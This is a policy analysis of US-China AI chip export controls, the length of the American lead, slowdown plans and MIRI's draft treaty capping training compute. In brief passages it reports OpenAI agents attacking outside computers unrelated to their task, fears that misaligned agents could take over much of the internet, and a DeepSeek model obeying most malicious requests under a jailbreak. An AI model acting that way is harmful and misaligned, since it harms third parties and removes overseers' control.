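Anthropic's *2028* (2026) makes the case for withholding chips with two scenarios for that year. In one, the United States has tightened its controls, and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones. In the other, it has not tightened them, and Chinese models are only a few months behind.

Anthropic argues that Chinese developers have talent, data and cheap energy but too few chips. It cites an analysis in which Huawei, a leading Chinese maker of AI chips, produces only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Chinese developers have kept up by using smuggled chips, renting chips in data centres abroad, and distilling American models, which means training their own models on the American models' answers. Anthropic expects Chinese developers to fall further behind if governments close these routes. Anthropic competes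 with these developers, so it would also benefit commercially.

In an August 2026 report on AI systems that do AI research, the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, estimates that the United States has a 50- to 100-fold advantage over China in producing AI computing power, but only a tenfold advantage in the computing power available for use. IFP attributes the difference to four gaps: approved sales of chips such as Nvidia's H200, smuggling, cloud services, and foundries that may be making chips for Chinese front companies. The tenfold advantage gives American models a lead of about eight months. Tighter controls could raise the advantage to well over a hundredfold, which IFP expects would add several months to the lead. Stopping distillation might add about seven more months, according to an industry estimate. In the best case, the lead would exceed two years.

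A rough calculation shows why such a large cut in chips gains so few months. Suppose that effective computing power, meaning chips multiplied by the efficiency of training methods, grows everywhere by a factor of g each year. A rival with 1/R of the leader's computing power then reaches the leader's present level after

T = log R / log g years.

A tenfold advantage and an eight-month lead imply a g of about 32. IFP thinks that efficiency alone may be improving tenfold or more each year, so this is not absurd. At that rate, a hundredfold advantage gives a lead of 16 months, so the United States would have to cut China's relative supply by nine-tenths just to double its lead. Adding seven months for distillation brings the total to 23 months, close to IFP's best case.

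The formula leaves out one effect that could make the lead much longer. Developers with more chips can run more experiments and so find better training methods, and this advantage will grow as AI systems do more of the research. Anthropic therefore expects a lead in chips to compound.

To close the gaps it lists, IFP recommends that Congress and the Department of Commerce stop all DUV immersion machines from reaching China. China can still buy some of these machines, which IFP considers the most important chokepoint in making AI chips. It also recommends that they restrict sales of the best American chips and require those chips to confirm their location, which would make smuggling harder. The department would keep a registry of who buys them. IFP also wants legal protection for AI companies that share information about distillation attacks, since antitrust law may discourage them from doing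 so.

There is good evidence that a shortage of chips slows Chinese developers. Anthropic reports that leading Chinese developers name it as a chief constraint. The White House has asserted that Moonshot AI trained Kimi K3, the best Chinese model when IFP wrote, on advanced Nvidia chips accessed through cloud services in Thailand. But Chinese developers have so far stayed within eight months of the frontier, despite having about a tenth of the computing power.

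### Using the lead for safety

A lead makes AI safer only if the leader uses it to be careful. Anthropic argues that a close race would push companies to release models before testing them properly and make governents afraid to regulate. It adds that Chinese developers take fewer precautions. In one American government test, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking method, compared with 8% for American models. This is a reason to worry about a Chinese lead, but it doesn't show that American companies would slow down if they had a longer one.

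In June 2026, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory safety testing of powerful AI models, but his argument for a lead by democracies was mostly about military and economic power. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares a country three years behind in AI to an army of medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. He wants democracies to form a coalition that shares chips and chipmaking machines among its members and denies them to adversaries. Joining would become steadily more attractive, and staying out more disadvantageous, until ideally the whole world joined. This plan resembles Chips for Peace, but members would also have to reject AI-powered repression. China could accept a rule on testing models far more easily than one on how it governs its people.

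By September, Amodei also wanted the leading companies to slow down. He gives two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026): AI had begun to speed up its own development, and a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside computers that had nothing to do with their task. He thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spent it on alignment, the work of making AI systems act as people intend. Under his plan, companies would let in outside evaluators, developers in democracies would agree on limits, and governments would try to coordinate with China.

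Amodei would let democracies slow down only by as much as they are ahead, a condition that *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) calls the "China clause". The present lead of about eight months is therefore too short for the slowdown of a year or two that Amodei wants, and even the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hopes for by 2028 would barely cover it. If US companies slow down for eight months and Chinese companies do not, the United States loses its lead and the bargaining power that came with it. IFP says a longer lead would provide both time and leverage, but that is true only if the United States keeps some of its lead or secures an agreement before slowing down.

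Amodei fears that a misaligned group of agents could take over much of the internet within six to 12 months. Yet according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he expects the United States to widen its lead over three to five years, which would give both sides room to negotiate limits later. If he is right about the danger, the most important precautions will have to be taken before the lead has widened.

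American companies also race one another, and a longer lead over China does not change that. Amodei's proposed limits among developers in democracies would address this race, but he says some forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support. In November, Amodei (2026) proposed putting speed limits and outside evaluators into law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He still opposed a pause and wanted to hold "the line on export controls" while the United States sought coordination with China.

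*America First*, an essay in the newsletter mtslive, raises the possibility that the United States could slow down alone, without China, if its lead is large enough. That would avoid years of diplomacy, but it would work only for a limited time. IFP expects dangerous capabilities to spread widely eventually because training keeps getting more efficient, and Chinese developers may then face the same risks as American ones. It therefore wants preparations for an agreement to start now.

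### Whether a rival kept behind would agree to limits

Anthropic thinks that talks with China have the best prospects when the United States has a large advantage, but it offers no historical case in which a rival accepted limits because the other side had a lead. Amodei's model for a speed limit on AI's development of better AI is SALT, the American-Soviet talks that capped missile numbers, according to *Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express. The Soviet Union signed the first SALT agreements in 1972, after catching up with the United States in land-based long-range missiles. This is only one case, but it fits the view that rivals accept limits when they are roughly equal.

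A limit on both countries' progress would hold China in second place. Whether China would still accept depends on what it expects to happen otherwise. Let p be the chance that it catches up without an agreement, G the value of catching up, B the cost of falling further behind instead, and L the loss it expects from AI accidents that the agreement would prevent. China gains by signing when

L + (1 − p)B > pG.

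With invented values of 100 for G, 60 for B and 10 for L, China signs if it puts its chance of catching up below about 44%. Withholding chips can help by lowering that chance. But if China came to fear accidents more and L rose to 40, it would sign at any chance below 62.5%, with no change in its chip supply.

The New Indian Express describes a more detailed model of the race by researchers at KU Leuven, a Belgian university, and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk. In one outcome, the leader pauses while the country behind sprints to catch up. This ends when the country behind comes to see a catastrophe as worse, but not when its chip supply is reduced. The larger the winner's advantage, the less room the model leaves for agreement. Comparing a lead in AI to Marines facing swordsmen may persuade Congress to tighten export controls, but it also gives Beijing reason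 to think that second place is intolerable.

Both calculations assume that China would respond to falling behind by signing an agreement or working harder, but it could respond more dangerously. Bauschard cites a 2025 FP Analytics report, which warned that if China's leaders thought American companies were close to human-level general AI, they might act against Taiwan or try to disrupt the American effort. As the American lead grew, they might think they had less time left to act. To sign, China would also have to believe that the United States would keep its word, but the United States needs the agreement less as its lead grows. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, supports export controls but doubts that treating China so openly as an adversary leads to good outcomes.

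The easier parts of the diplomatic plan do not depend on a lead. Amodei suggests starting with narrow agreements, such as a ban on AI assistance with biological weapons and a requirement to test powerful models before release. These would leave China free to catch up. IFP wants Washington to use its official AI dialogue with Beijing to write common guidelines for managing rapid gains in AI capability, and to discuss which verification technologies each side might accept. It also wants other countries' national AI institutes to work with China's on both tasks. In 2024, when nobody had a two-year lead, Chinese and American companies signed the same voluntary safety commitments in Seoul.

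The Toda Peace Institute's *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* argues that if AI is as dangerous as Amodei thinks, rules can't stop at the coalition's borders. Amodei does want to include China eventually, but his plan means accepting the risk from Chinese AI in the meantime, along with the risk that tighter controls will make China less willing to cooperate later.

### Selling chips to keep China dependent

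Nvidia wants to sell at least some chips to China. It argues that sales would build a Chinese market around American technology, and it favours a more open relationship because so many AI researchers work in China, according to Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). The Trump administration has made a similar argument. In July 2025, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said on television that the United States should sell China enough chips for its developers to become "addicted" to American technology, while keeping the best chips from them.

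Supporters of selling chips to China argue that the sales hold back Chinese chipmakers. A Chinese developer that can buy from Nvidia will write its software for Nvidia's chips and has less reason to put up with Huawei's. Huawei then loses income and the customer feedback that would help it improve. As long as this continues, the United States can threaten to stop selling. After a complete ban, it could no longer make that threat, and Huawei would have the whole Chinese market.

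CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* describes the general argument against strict controls, which is that they encourage other countries to develop competing technology that may end up better. The alternative is to "flood the zone" with American products until they become the global standard. Winter-Levy collected two precedents that supporters of diffusion often cite. American controls on commercial satellites may have helped foreign space industries grow, and British controls on textile machinery exports during the Industrial Revolution mainly limited the market for British firms.

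Opponents reply that China will build its own chips no matter which foreign chips it can buy. Anthropic points out that the Made in China 2025 strategy and the national chip investment fund began years before the export controls. It also quotes a Chinese cloud company executive who dismissed the idea that imported chips would slow the country's drive for self-sufficiency. In *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Chhabra (2025), who is Anthropic's head of national security, told the US Senate that Beijing wants the rest of the world to depend on China while China depends on nobody. On this view, China would buy American chips only until it could replace them.

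These replies are stronger against the claim about Beijing than against the one about Chinese companies. The government can subsidise Huawei whatever Nvidia does, but subsidies don't replace demanding customers, and a developer under pressure to keep up will choose the better chip if it is allowed to. However, Nvidia's customers are becoming less dependent on its software. If AI systems can move a developer's models to AMD's chips in three days, they may eventually do the same for Huawei's.

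Making China dependent on American chips also shortens the American lead. Suppose China can supply one unit of computing power for itself. For American chips to make up three-quarters of its total, the United States would have to sell it three units, which would quadruple what China has. With the same formula and growth rate as before, the American lead shrinks by about five months. IFP adds that chips are scarce, so every one that goes to China is one fewer for American users.

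The leverage would also work slowly. If Washington stopped sales, China would keep the chips it had already bought and would feel the loss only as they became outdated. The threat of a cutoff might suit a long negotiation over limits on AI, but it would do little to stop a dangerous training run already in progress. The United States would also have to be willing to stop sales over a safety violation, against the wishes of the companies that had come to rely on them.

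Supporters of withholding chips from China do not object to selling them to most other countries. Anthropic wants the United States to promote exports of American AI, and Chhabra wants American models to run on American chips in data centres around the world. They disagree with Nvidia about sales to China and about Chinese companies' use of American chips in other countries.

### Leading without a slowdown agreement

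David Sacks, an AI adviser to President Trump and formerly the White House "AI czar", rejects the bargain that Amodei hopes a lead would bring. In September 2026, he said that China had "already rejected" slowing down the most advanced AI, and that nobody could check whether it kept a promise to do so. "We don't have trust and we can't verify," he said, according to the Associated Press. He contrasted this with nuclear arms control, where the United States could check on the Soviet Union. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, had said on 8 September that the United States can't pause "because the Chinese won't pause", the Center for American Progress reports.

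There is some evidence that China has rejected a slowdown, but it is limited. *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026) reports that on 14 September China's foreign ministry called the American debate about AI risk "fear-mongering". The same day, Trump wrote that the only guardrail the United States needed was a strong and smart president. Neither government was responding to a proposal from the other. It is still unknown how China would respond to a serious American proposal that included limits on American companies.

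Sacks's argument about verification is stronger, and Anthropic agrees with much of it. According to CFR's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, the company has acknowledged that "training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos", and that a country that secretly continued training could take the lead. In response, IFP calls for a national programme to build better verification tools. If such tools worked, this objection would lose most of its force, though Sacks would still have others.

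He is open to some talks, mostly on light agreements, but objects to heavy ones. In May 2026, he thought the two countries might agree on cybersecurity standards and on keeping dangerous models from rogue actors, according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House 'AI czar' says US, China could find AI common ground*. He also spoke well of the 2024 understanding between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping to keep AI away from nuclear weapons systems.

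Sacks puts the American lead at six to nine months, close to IFP's estimate, but draws the opposite conclusion. In Fox Business' *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*, he says that "every month counts", and that a regulator that approves AI models the way the Food and Drug Administration approves drugs could make the United States lose the race. He accepts that some models pose serious cybersecurity problems, but sees very little evidence of an imminent catastrophe. Slowing down wastes the lead if he is right about the risk, but if he is wrong, winning the race would not protect the United States from an accident in its own laboratories, or from one in China a few months later.

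### What a lead is for

The three positions would lead to different policies even if everyone agreed on how large the American lead was.

| Position | Purpose of the lead | What the United States would do with a two-year lead |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold chips (Anthropic, IFP) | Time for safety work, and power to bargain | Slow the riskiest work and seek limits with China |
| Sell some chips (Nvidia, Lutnick) | Keeping American technology the standard | Go on selling, and keep the option to stop |
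| No slowdown agreement (Sacks, Bessent) | Staying ahead of China | Try to make it longer |

The last column is partly inference, since nobody has yet had a two-year lead to use. A government can sell chips and still refuse a slowdown agreement, as the Trump administration has done. Withholding chips is equally compatible with Amodei's plan to bargain and with a plan never to bargain.

China can't tell from an export ban whether Washington means to negotiate later or to stay ahead for good. It has reason to prepare for a permanent American lead by building its own chips and resisting limits until it has those chips. This is a problem for anyone who hopes that a lead will persuade China to negotiate. Washington could make later negotiation more believable by stating in advance how large a lead it wants and which limits on its own companies it would then accept.

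## The case for joint control of chips by the United States and China

Some researchers think the United States and China should agree on limits on AI training now, without waiting for either side to secure a lead. They fear that nobody could control superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at all mental work, and that it would endanger the country that built it along with everyone else. If so, neither government would gain from winning the race. The two could jointly cap AI training and use the narrow chip supply chain to enforce the cap on themselves and every other country.

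The most detailed plan comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that works on the dangers of superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty with 15 articles. It estimates that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the two countries paused, somebody else would probably catch up within a couple of years. The treaty would therefore cover the whole world, with the United States and China managing it.

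### MIRI's draft treaty

The United States and China would be the only initial members of an Executive Council, which would decide by consensus. Other countries could join the treaty, and the Council could later give some of them a seat. A technical body would do the daily work under a director-general, who could change the limits immediately in an emergency, but only for 30 days without the Council's approval.

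The draft bans any training run above 10^24 FLOP. For a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer would have to show the technical body its code and data, use only methods from an approved list, and get written permission from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs would need no permission. Developers could train existing models further with up to 10^23 FLOP and keep running them, partly because many are already free to download and nobody can recall them. The technical body could exempt safe uses, such as medical technology and self-driving cars, even for runs above 10^24 FLOP.

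Within 120 days, each member would have to find every cluster of AI chips more powerful than 16 H100s and bring it into a declared site that inspectors can visit. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals. Owners would keep their chips. A large data centre could stay where it is, while the owner of a small cluster might have to move it into a bigger building and use it over a network, as cloud customers already do. If inspectors could not tell what the chips at a site were doing, the operator would have to switch them off.

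The technical body would also track new chips from the factory to a declared site, and any factory it could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Members could sell chips to one another fairly freely, but they would need the Council's consent to sell the machines that make AI chips, because a country might otherwise join, build up a chip industry and then leave. The Council could cap the number of AI chips made each year, so that no country had enough spare capacity to build superintelligence quickly after breaking the treaty.

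Limits on chips would not work for long if training methods kept improving. The draft therefore restricts research on better training methods for general-purpose AI, on training spread across many sites, and on better AI chips and ways to make them. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They think it could work here because only about 5,000 people at the leading AI companies do this research, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Governments would interview researchers, track where they work, and place auditors in some organisations.

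This part of the plan has become less convincing. Scher and colleagues would let companies keep running existing models because, in August 2025, those models did not seem able to contribute much to AI research. By September 2026, Amodei was warning that AI had begun to speed up its own development. Scher and colleagues accept that once models can contribute much to AI research, a treaty must control how people use them as well as how developers train them, and that use is much harder to check.

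Countries outside the treaty could not buy chips or chipmaking machines from members. MIRI also suggests that members ban imports of AI services from these countries. Countries that joined could use the members' supervised computing clusters, and poorer ones would get help with the cost of monitoring. Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement would also refuse chips to outsiders, but MIRI's plan goes much further. If sanctions failed to stop a project aimed at superintelligence, a member could sabotage it with a cyberattack, seize its chips or, as a last resort, bomb the site. The version in MIRI's *Summary* (2026) would require members to "assist, or not impede, reasonable measures" to enforce the ban on outsiders, but not to enforce it themselves. Before leaving, a member would have to give a year's notice and hand over or disable its AI clusters and chipmaking equipment.

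### Why the limits differ a thousandfold

Three other plans would cap training worldwide. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes a "Compute Pause Button", a set of controls that would let governments halt large training runs. *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues, 2025) aims to prevent superintelligence for 20 years. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) proposes that governments block AI that combines high capability, generality and autonomy, and encourage more limited tools instead. Koopmanschap and Barten collected the limits in the table. The times are for chips running at 40% of their peak 8-bit speed, as in the earlier example of a 30-day training run.

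| Plan | Training banned above | Oversight starts at | Time for 10,000 H100s to reach the ban | Main controls on chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | A day and a half | Moving chips to monitored sites |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | Not set | Two weeks | Limits built into chips, tracking, production quotas |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Four years | Licences, a chip registry, kill switches |
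| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Four years | Chips that need regular permission to keep running |

The 10^25 figure is less definite than the table suggests. Al Ramiah and colleagues mention it only as an example of a first ceiling that would trigger closer scrutiny. Koopmanschap, who worked on both papers, and Barten list it as a ban.

Nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, so each proposed limit depends on how much risk its supporters will accept and what other measures they rely on. Scher and colleagues want a wide safety margin. They set their limit slightly below what developers were using for models near the frontier in August 2025, partly to allow for better training methods. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year, as they assume, an ability that now takes 10^27 FLOP would take 10^24 in a little over six years.

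Aguirre can set a higher cap because he means it only to stop a runaway to superintelligence. He accepts in Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI* that a cap would have to be quite low to stop dangerous human-level AI as well. For the latter, he relies on licensing and on strict legal liability, which in some cases would make company leaders criminally responsible. His cap may also count more computation than the others do. The total for a distilled model would have to include the training of the larger model it came from, so a developer could not get under the cap by copying a rival's model. A separate limit of 10^20 FLOP per second would keep AI systems from running too fast.

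Miotti's own threshold for the ban has risen a thousandfold, from 10^24 FLOP in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, an earlier draft that he worked on, to 10^27 FLOP in *A Narrow Path*. *AI breakout time* argues against any fixed cap on chips or training, and would base the limit on how long a skilled team would need to break out of the pause. This time is closer to what governments care about, but much harder to measure than FLOP.

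The lowest limit would forbid a new model on the scale of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model trained with about 3×10^24 FLOP. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 FLOP. A limit of 10^25 FLOP would allow another DeepSeek-V3, but not the 30-day run on 10,000 H100s, which came to 2×10^25 FLOP.

The effect of a 10^27 cap today is less clear, because public figures for the largest models are scarce. A developer with 100,000 H100s would need about five months to reach it, and one with a million would need about two weeks. Few companies have that many chips, so the two higher caps would probably restrict only the few richest developers. The lowest cap would stop most serious work on new general-purpose models.

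### Limiting data centres instead

Albert Wenger, an American venture capitalist, proposed something much simpler in August 2026. In *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence*, a post on his blog Continuations, he suggests that the United States and China limit how many gigawatts of new data centres each may build, but he gives no number. Other countries could join, and might be allowed to build more to serve their own people.

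Wenger expects even a rough limit to cause a significant delay, because he thinks AI that improves itself will need huge amounts of new capacity. Inspectors would mainly have to find large buildings and measure their power supply, without reading anyone's training code. But the limit would not apply to existing data centres. One gigawatt is enough for roughly a million H100s, which could reach Aguirre's cap in two weeks. Companies could also get more compute from the same power by replacing old chips with more efficient ones. Wenger's plan would slow the growth of AI but would not rule out any particular training run. Still, the two governments could probably agree on it sooner than on MIRI's 15 articles.

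### Why two signatures are not enough

The United States and China could sign a treaty on their own, but they would need Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands to count or stop the world's chip production. By signing, China would open its chip factories to inspection, which American export controls cannot achieve. Inspectors would still need permission from the other three governments to enter the factories of TSMC, SK Hynix and ASML.

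Taiwan is the hardest case, because China claims it as its territory and would not want it to sign as a state. Scher and colleagues point out that Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, yet says it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles and accepts IAEA inspections under a three-way agreement with the agency and the United States. It could accept chip inspections in a similar way. However, their draft would make the technical body pass everything it learned to the United States and China, so Taiwan would have good reason to fear that details of TSMC's methods would reach Chinese chipmakers.

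The Netherlands would lose control over its most valuable exports. Sales of chipmaking machines would need the consent of both Council members, so China could stop ASML from selling a machine to TSMC, and the United States could stop a sale to China. A cap on AI chips would shrink the market for South Korean memory. The research restrictions would keep Dutch, Taiwanese and South Korean firms from developing better AI chips or better ways to make them. Their governments would have no vote on these restrictions unless the Council admitted them, though Scher and colleagues expect it to consider admitting states with "specific leverage over AI development".

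Other plans would involve the suppliers earlier. In the *Appendixes* to Keep the Future Human, Aguirre proposes that the United States, China and every other country with advanced chip factories negotiate the treaty together. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that chipmaking countries divide up production quotas, much as the oil exporters in OPEC do. Their examples are the United States, the European Union, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan. A quota system that excluded China would give it a strong reason to expand its own production, so China would have to join as well.

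### Whether governments would agree

None of these researchers thinks governments are ready. Scher and colleagues say neither the US nor the Chinese government is worried enough about superintelligence to stop developing it, and Aguirre calls political and social will the "key missing ingredient". He thinks only intense campaigning or a serious AI disaster will create that will.

Scher and colleagues argue that leaders would act if they understood the danger, because no other industry is allowed to run a 10% risk of killing everyone. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents from top AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI outperformed people at every task. That is a good reason to take the danger seriously, but 10% is the risk without a treaty, and a government would gain only the amount by which the treaty lowers it. A secret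 project with an even chance of defeating the treaty would cut that gain by about half.

The two governments could start with smaller steps. Scher and colleagues outline a path that begins with a joint promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The governments would then exchange confidential yearly reports on their most powerful systems and warn each other before very large training runs. They would negotiate limits only after that. The early steps would require little commitment and would be worth taking even if the limits never followed.

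Aguirre proposes that the United States go first by asking companies to stop any training run above 10^27 FLOP while it talks to other governments. Washington could lift the pause if those governments refused to do the same. The pause would show China that the United States was willing to restrict its own companies, which an export ban cannot do. It would also shrink the American lead, so the people who value that lead most would oppose it.

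### Sovereignty and the use of force

Under MIRI's draft, foreign officials could refuse permission for a company to train a model in its own country. To soften this, Scher and colleagues would let military and intelligence sites have more automated checks and fewer foreign visitors, and would limit surprise inspections to 20 a year in each country. Aguirre's plan would be less intrusive because most of the oversight would run through a few chip companies, and the chips would report how much computing they did without revealing data or models.

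MIRI's concessions to sovereignty also weaken the treaty. A surprise inspection would need the consent of the whole Council, so the United States and China could each veto inspections of their own sites, while smaller members could not. Each of the two powers would have to rely on its own intelligence services to catch the other cheating.

The threat of force has the same imbalance. Scher and colleagues cite the bombing of Iraq in 1998, the Israeli and American airstrikes on Iran in 2025, and Stuxnet, a cyberweapon that destroyed Iranian uranium centrifuges. Neither Iraq nor Iran had nuclear weapons. An attack on a data centre in China or the United States could lead to nuclear war, so neither government could count on force to hold the other to the treaty. North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions, shows that even a much weaker state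 can sometimes resist pressure.

### Lost benefits and concentrated power

Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty would mean giving up useful AI, hurting industry and financial markets, and ending the American lead. People could keep using today's models, and scientists could still build AI for specific tasks such as finding new drugs. But nobody could train much better general-purpose models, possibly for decades.

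Wenger thinks a slowdown would help business. He argues that companies are years away from making full use of the models they have, and that AI developers keep spending mainly because their rivals do, so a limit on all of them would let revenue catch up with investment. He expects share prices to fall, but would rather have a controlled fall now than a crash later. His argument works for a pause of a few years, but over several decades companies would come to make full use of the models they had, and each further year of the pause would cost more.

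The treaty's managers would also have unusual power, because they would decide which AI research was legal and monitor the people who do it. Scher and colleagues admit that governments could abuse this power, and propose narrow legal powers, transparency and shared control as safeguards. They argue that the alternative is worse, because if a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in the world. This argument will persuade only readers who think someone could build such a system fairly soon.

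Any member could suggest changes to the treaty, but only the Council could adopt them, and either the United States or China could block any loosening of the limits. The two countries that lead in AI today would therefore decide when other countries were allowed to catch up.

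## The case that chip controls obstruct cooperation

MIRI's proposed treaty would require China to let inspectors into its chip factories, while the United States is trying to stop those factories from buying advanced machines. Critics of the American policy think that using chip supplies as a weapon makes safety agreements harder to reach, even if the restrictions are partly meant to improve safety.

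The Cairo Review essay *A Costly Illusion of Control* (mid-2025) states this view most strongly. It argues that American policy has blocked an international safety regime for advanced AI and will keep doing so, because no worldwide rules can work without China's government and companies. The Chatham House comment *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) criticises the controls on other grounds. It argues that smugglers evade them, developers work around them, and Washington changes them too often for its allies to plan.

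### Why safety proposals look like containment

Many of the researchers who first proposed controlling AI through compute worried about misuse by anyone, including terrorists. The Cairo Review describes how American policymakers narrowed that worry to China in 2021 and 2022, then imposed sweeping chip controls in October 2022. When Chinese officials hear a proposal to limit compute for safety, they therefore already know such limits as a way to slow China down.

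Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* calls for both cooperation with China and measures to widen the American lead. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, called this contradictory in People's Daily Online's *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026). The state-run newspaper Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" and said its true aim was to curb China's AI and shut China out of global governance, according to NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"*.

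China's official reply was milder. On 14 September, the foreign ministry complained of fearmongering, and its spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, said that confrontation and "vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, according to WYSO's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). Poe Zhao, an analyst of Chinese technology, told The Indian Express that Guo was responding to Amodei's framing of the issue and had not taken a position on any method of pacing AI.

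China's Ministry of Commerce had been harsher on 9 September, three days before Amodei published. It was responding to a US security advisory that accused Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Its statement, *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026), accused the United States of seeking "technological hegemony and a monopoly on computing power". The ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese AI companies, but it also offered talks on equal terms.

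The suspicion extends beyond officials. Zhang (2026), in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, translates a widely read blog post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher who does not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to make the most advanced AI cheap and open to everyone. Researchers like Liu would have to carry out any limits Beijing accepted.

An example with invented numbers shows how a chip ban could change how Beijing interprets a safety proposal. Suppose Chinese officials initially think Washington is equally likely to want safety or containment. They expect a government that wants safety to attach a chip ban 30% of the time, and one that wants containment to do so 90% of the time. After seeing a ban, they put the chance of containment at 75%. Suppose the proposal also sets binding limits on American companies, which they expect 60% of the time from a government that wants safety and 10% of the time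 from one that wants containment. Their estimate of the chance of containment then falls to 33%, below the initial 50%.

China's stated terms for talks also support this view. On 30 August, Yuyuantantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster, wrote that the United States must first prove that its own AI companies face the same rules on safety, disclosure and audits. It also called for the two sides to agree on which issues are real security threats and which are only competition. Officials often use the account to signal policy, according to Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026). The conditions Bloomberg reported did not include an end to chip controls. US limits on its own companies may therefore do more to open serious talks than more chip shipments would.

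American restrictions can also obstruct cooperation more directly. The Cairo Review notes that Washington has blacklisted several leading Chinese AI organisations, which makes it harder for them to take part in international conferences. No leading Chinese AI company attended the 2025 meeting in Singapore where researchers drew up shared priorities for AI safety, though Chinese academics and safety researchers did.

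### A push towards Chinese chips

Critics also think the controls are speeding up China's efforts to become self-sufficient. The Cairo Review expects the pressure on Chinese developers to ease as domestic chipmakers expand, and reports that former Google head Eric Schmidt now more or less admits the controls have sped up China's progress. Ng and Chan (2026), in *Xi offers AI olive branch to the world*, also write that American-led restrictions have spurred China to develop its own technology. They report that Huawei showed a large AI computing system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026.

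Chatham House gives two more examples of Chinese companies adapting. Huawei released its Mate60 Pro phone in 2023 despite American controls on 5G technology, and DeepSeek used better memory management and synthetic data (training data produced by AI systems) to build competitive models. Neither example shows how fast Chinese chipmaking would have grown without the controls. Chatham House also accepts that the controls limit the computing resources of Chinese companies.

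If the controls do speed up Chinese production, they weaken chip tracking as well as American bargaining power. Inspectors could count TSMC's chips with Taiwan's consent, but they would need Beijing's to count chips made in China. As Chinese developers move to domestic chips, a growing share of the world's supply will fall outside any tracking system that China has not joined. Supplier states could not withhold those chips or keep a full record of them.

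China has retaliated with chokepoints of its own, including bans on exports of critical minerals and rare earths. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told WYSO that each country wants to prevent the other from establishing a chokepoint over it. Each time one country cuts off supplies, both governments therefore have another reason to separate their supply chains, which would make a treaty that tracked chips harder to run.

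### Promises and threats that may not last

Chatham House has described US policy on chip exports as "inconsistent and mercurial". President Trump scrapped the Biden administration's AI diffusion rule in May 2025 and later allowed sales of Nvidia's H200 to China with a 25% tariff, while members of Congress tried to tighten the controls.

In May 2025, shortly after trade talks in Geneva had produced a truce, the US Department of Commerce issued guidance that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere in the world violated American export controls. China's commerce ministry said this seriously undermined the consensus from Geneva, according to Global Times' *China urges US to correct Huawei chip curbs* (2025). The US softened the wording to a warning about risks, but the ministry said the guidance was still discriminatory.

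A country that limits its AI training loses time that it cannot get back if the other side breaks the deal. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance each year that Washington cancels its half of the deal. The chance that the deal survives four years is then 0.8^4, or about 41%. China would be foolish to accept a long pause on those terms, but it might agree to limit training one month at a time, in exchange for some chips each month.

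Reversals also make threats less believable. Washington banned sales of Nvidia's H20 to China in April 2025 and later allowed the more powerful H200, so a Chinese company facing a new ban may wait for it to be lifted. Congress could make the controls steadier by writing them into law, but then a president could not easily lift them as part of a bargain, and chips would be much less useful in negotiations.

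### The cost to allies

Any agreement that limits AI would need help from the other supplier countries, and critics fear that Washington is using up those countries' goodwill. The Cairo Review says that the 2022 controls dragged Japan and the Netherlands "unwillingly" into the US-China contest and that both have kept resisting parts of them.

Companies in such countries can face demands from both sides. In May 2025, China's commerce ministry warned that any organisation or individual that helped carry out the American guidance on Huawei chips might be breaking Chinese law. In *Anger over Ascend guidance and "AI containment"*, Bishop (2025) points out that this made the chips much riskier to use outside China, because a company might break American law by using them and Chinese law by cooperating with Washington.

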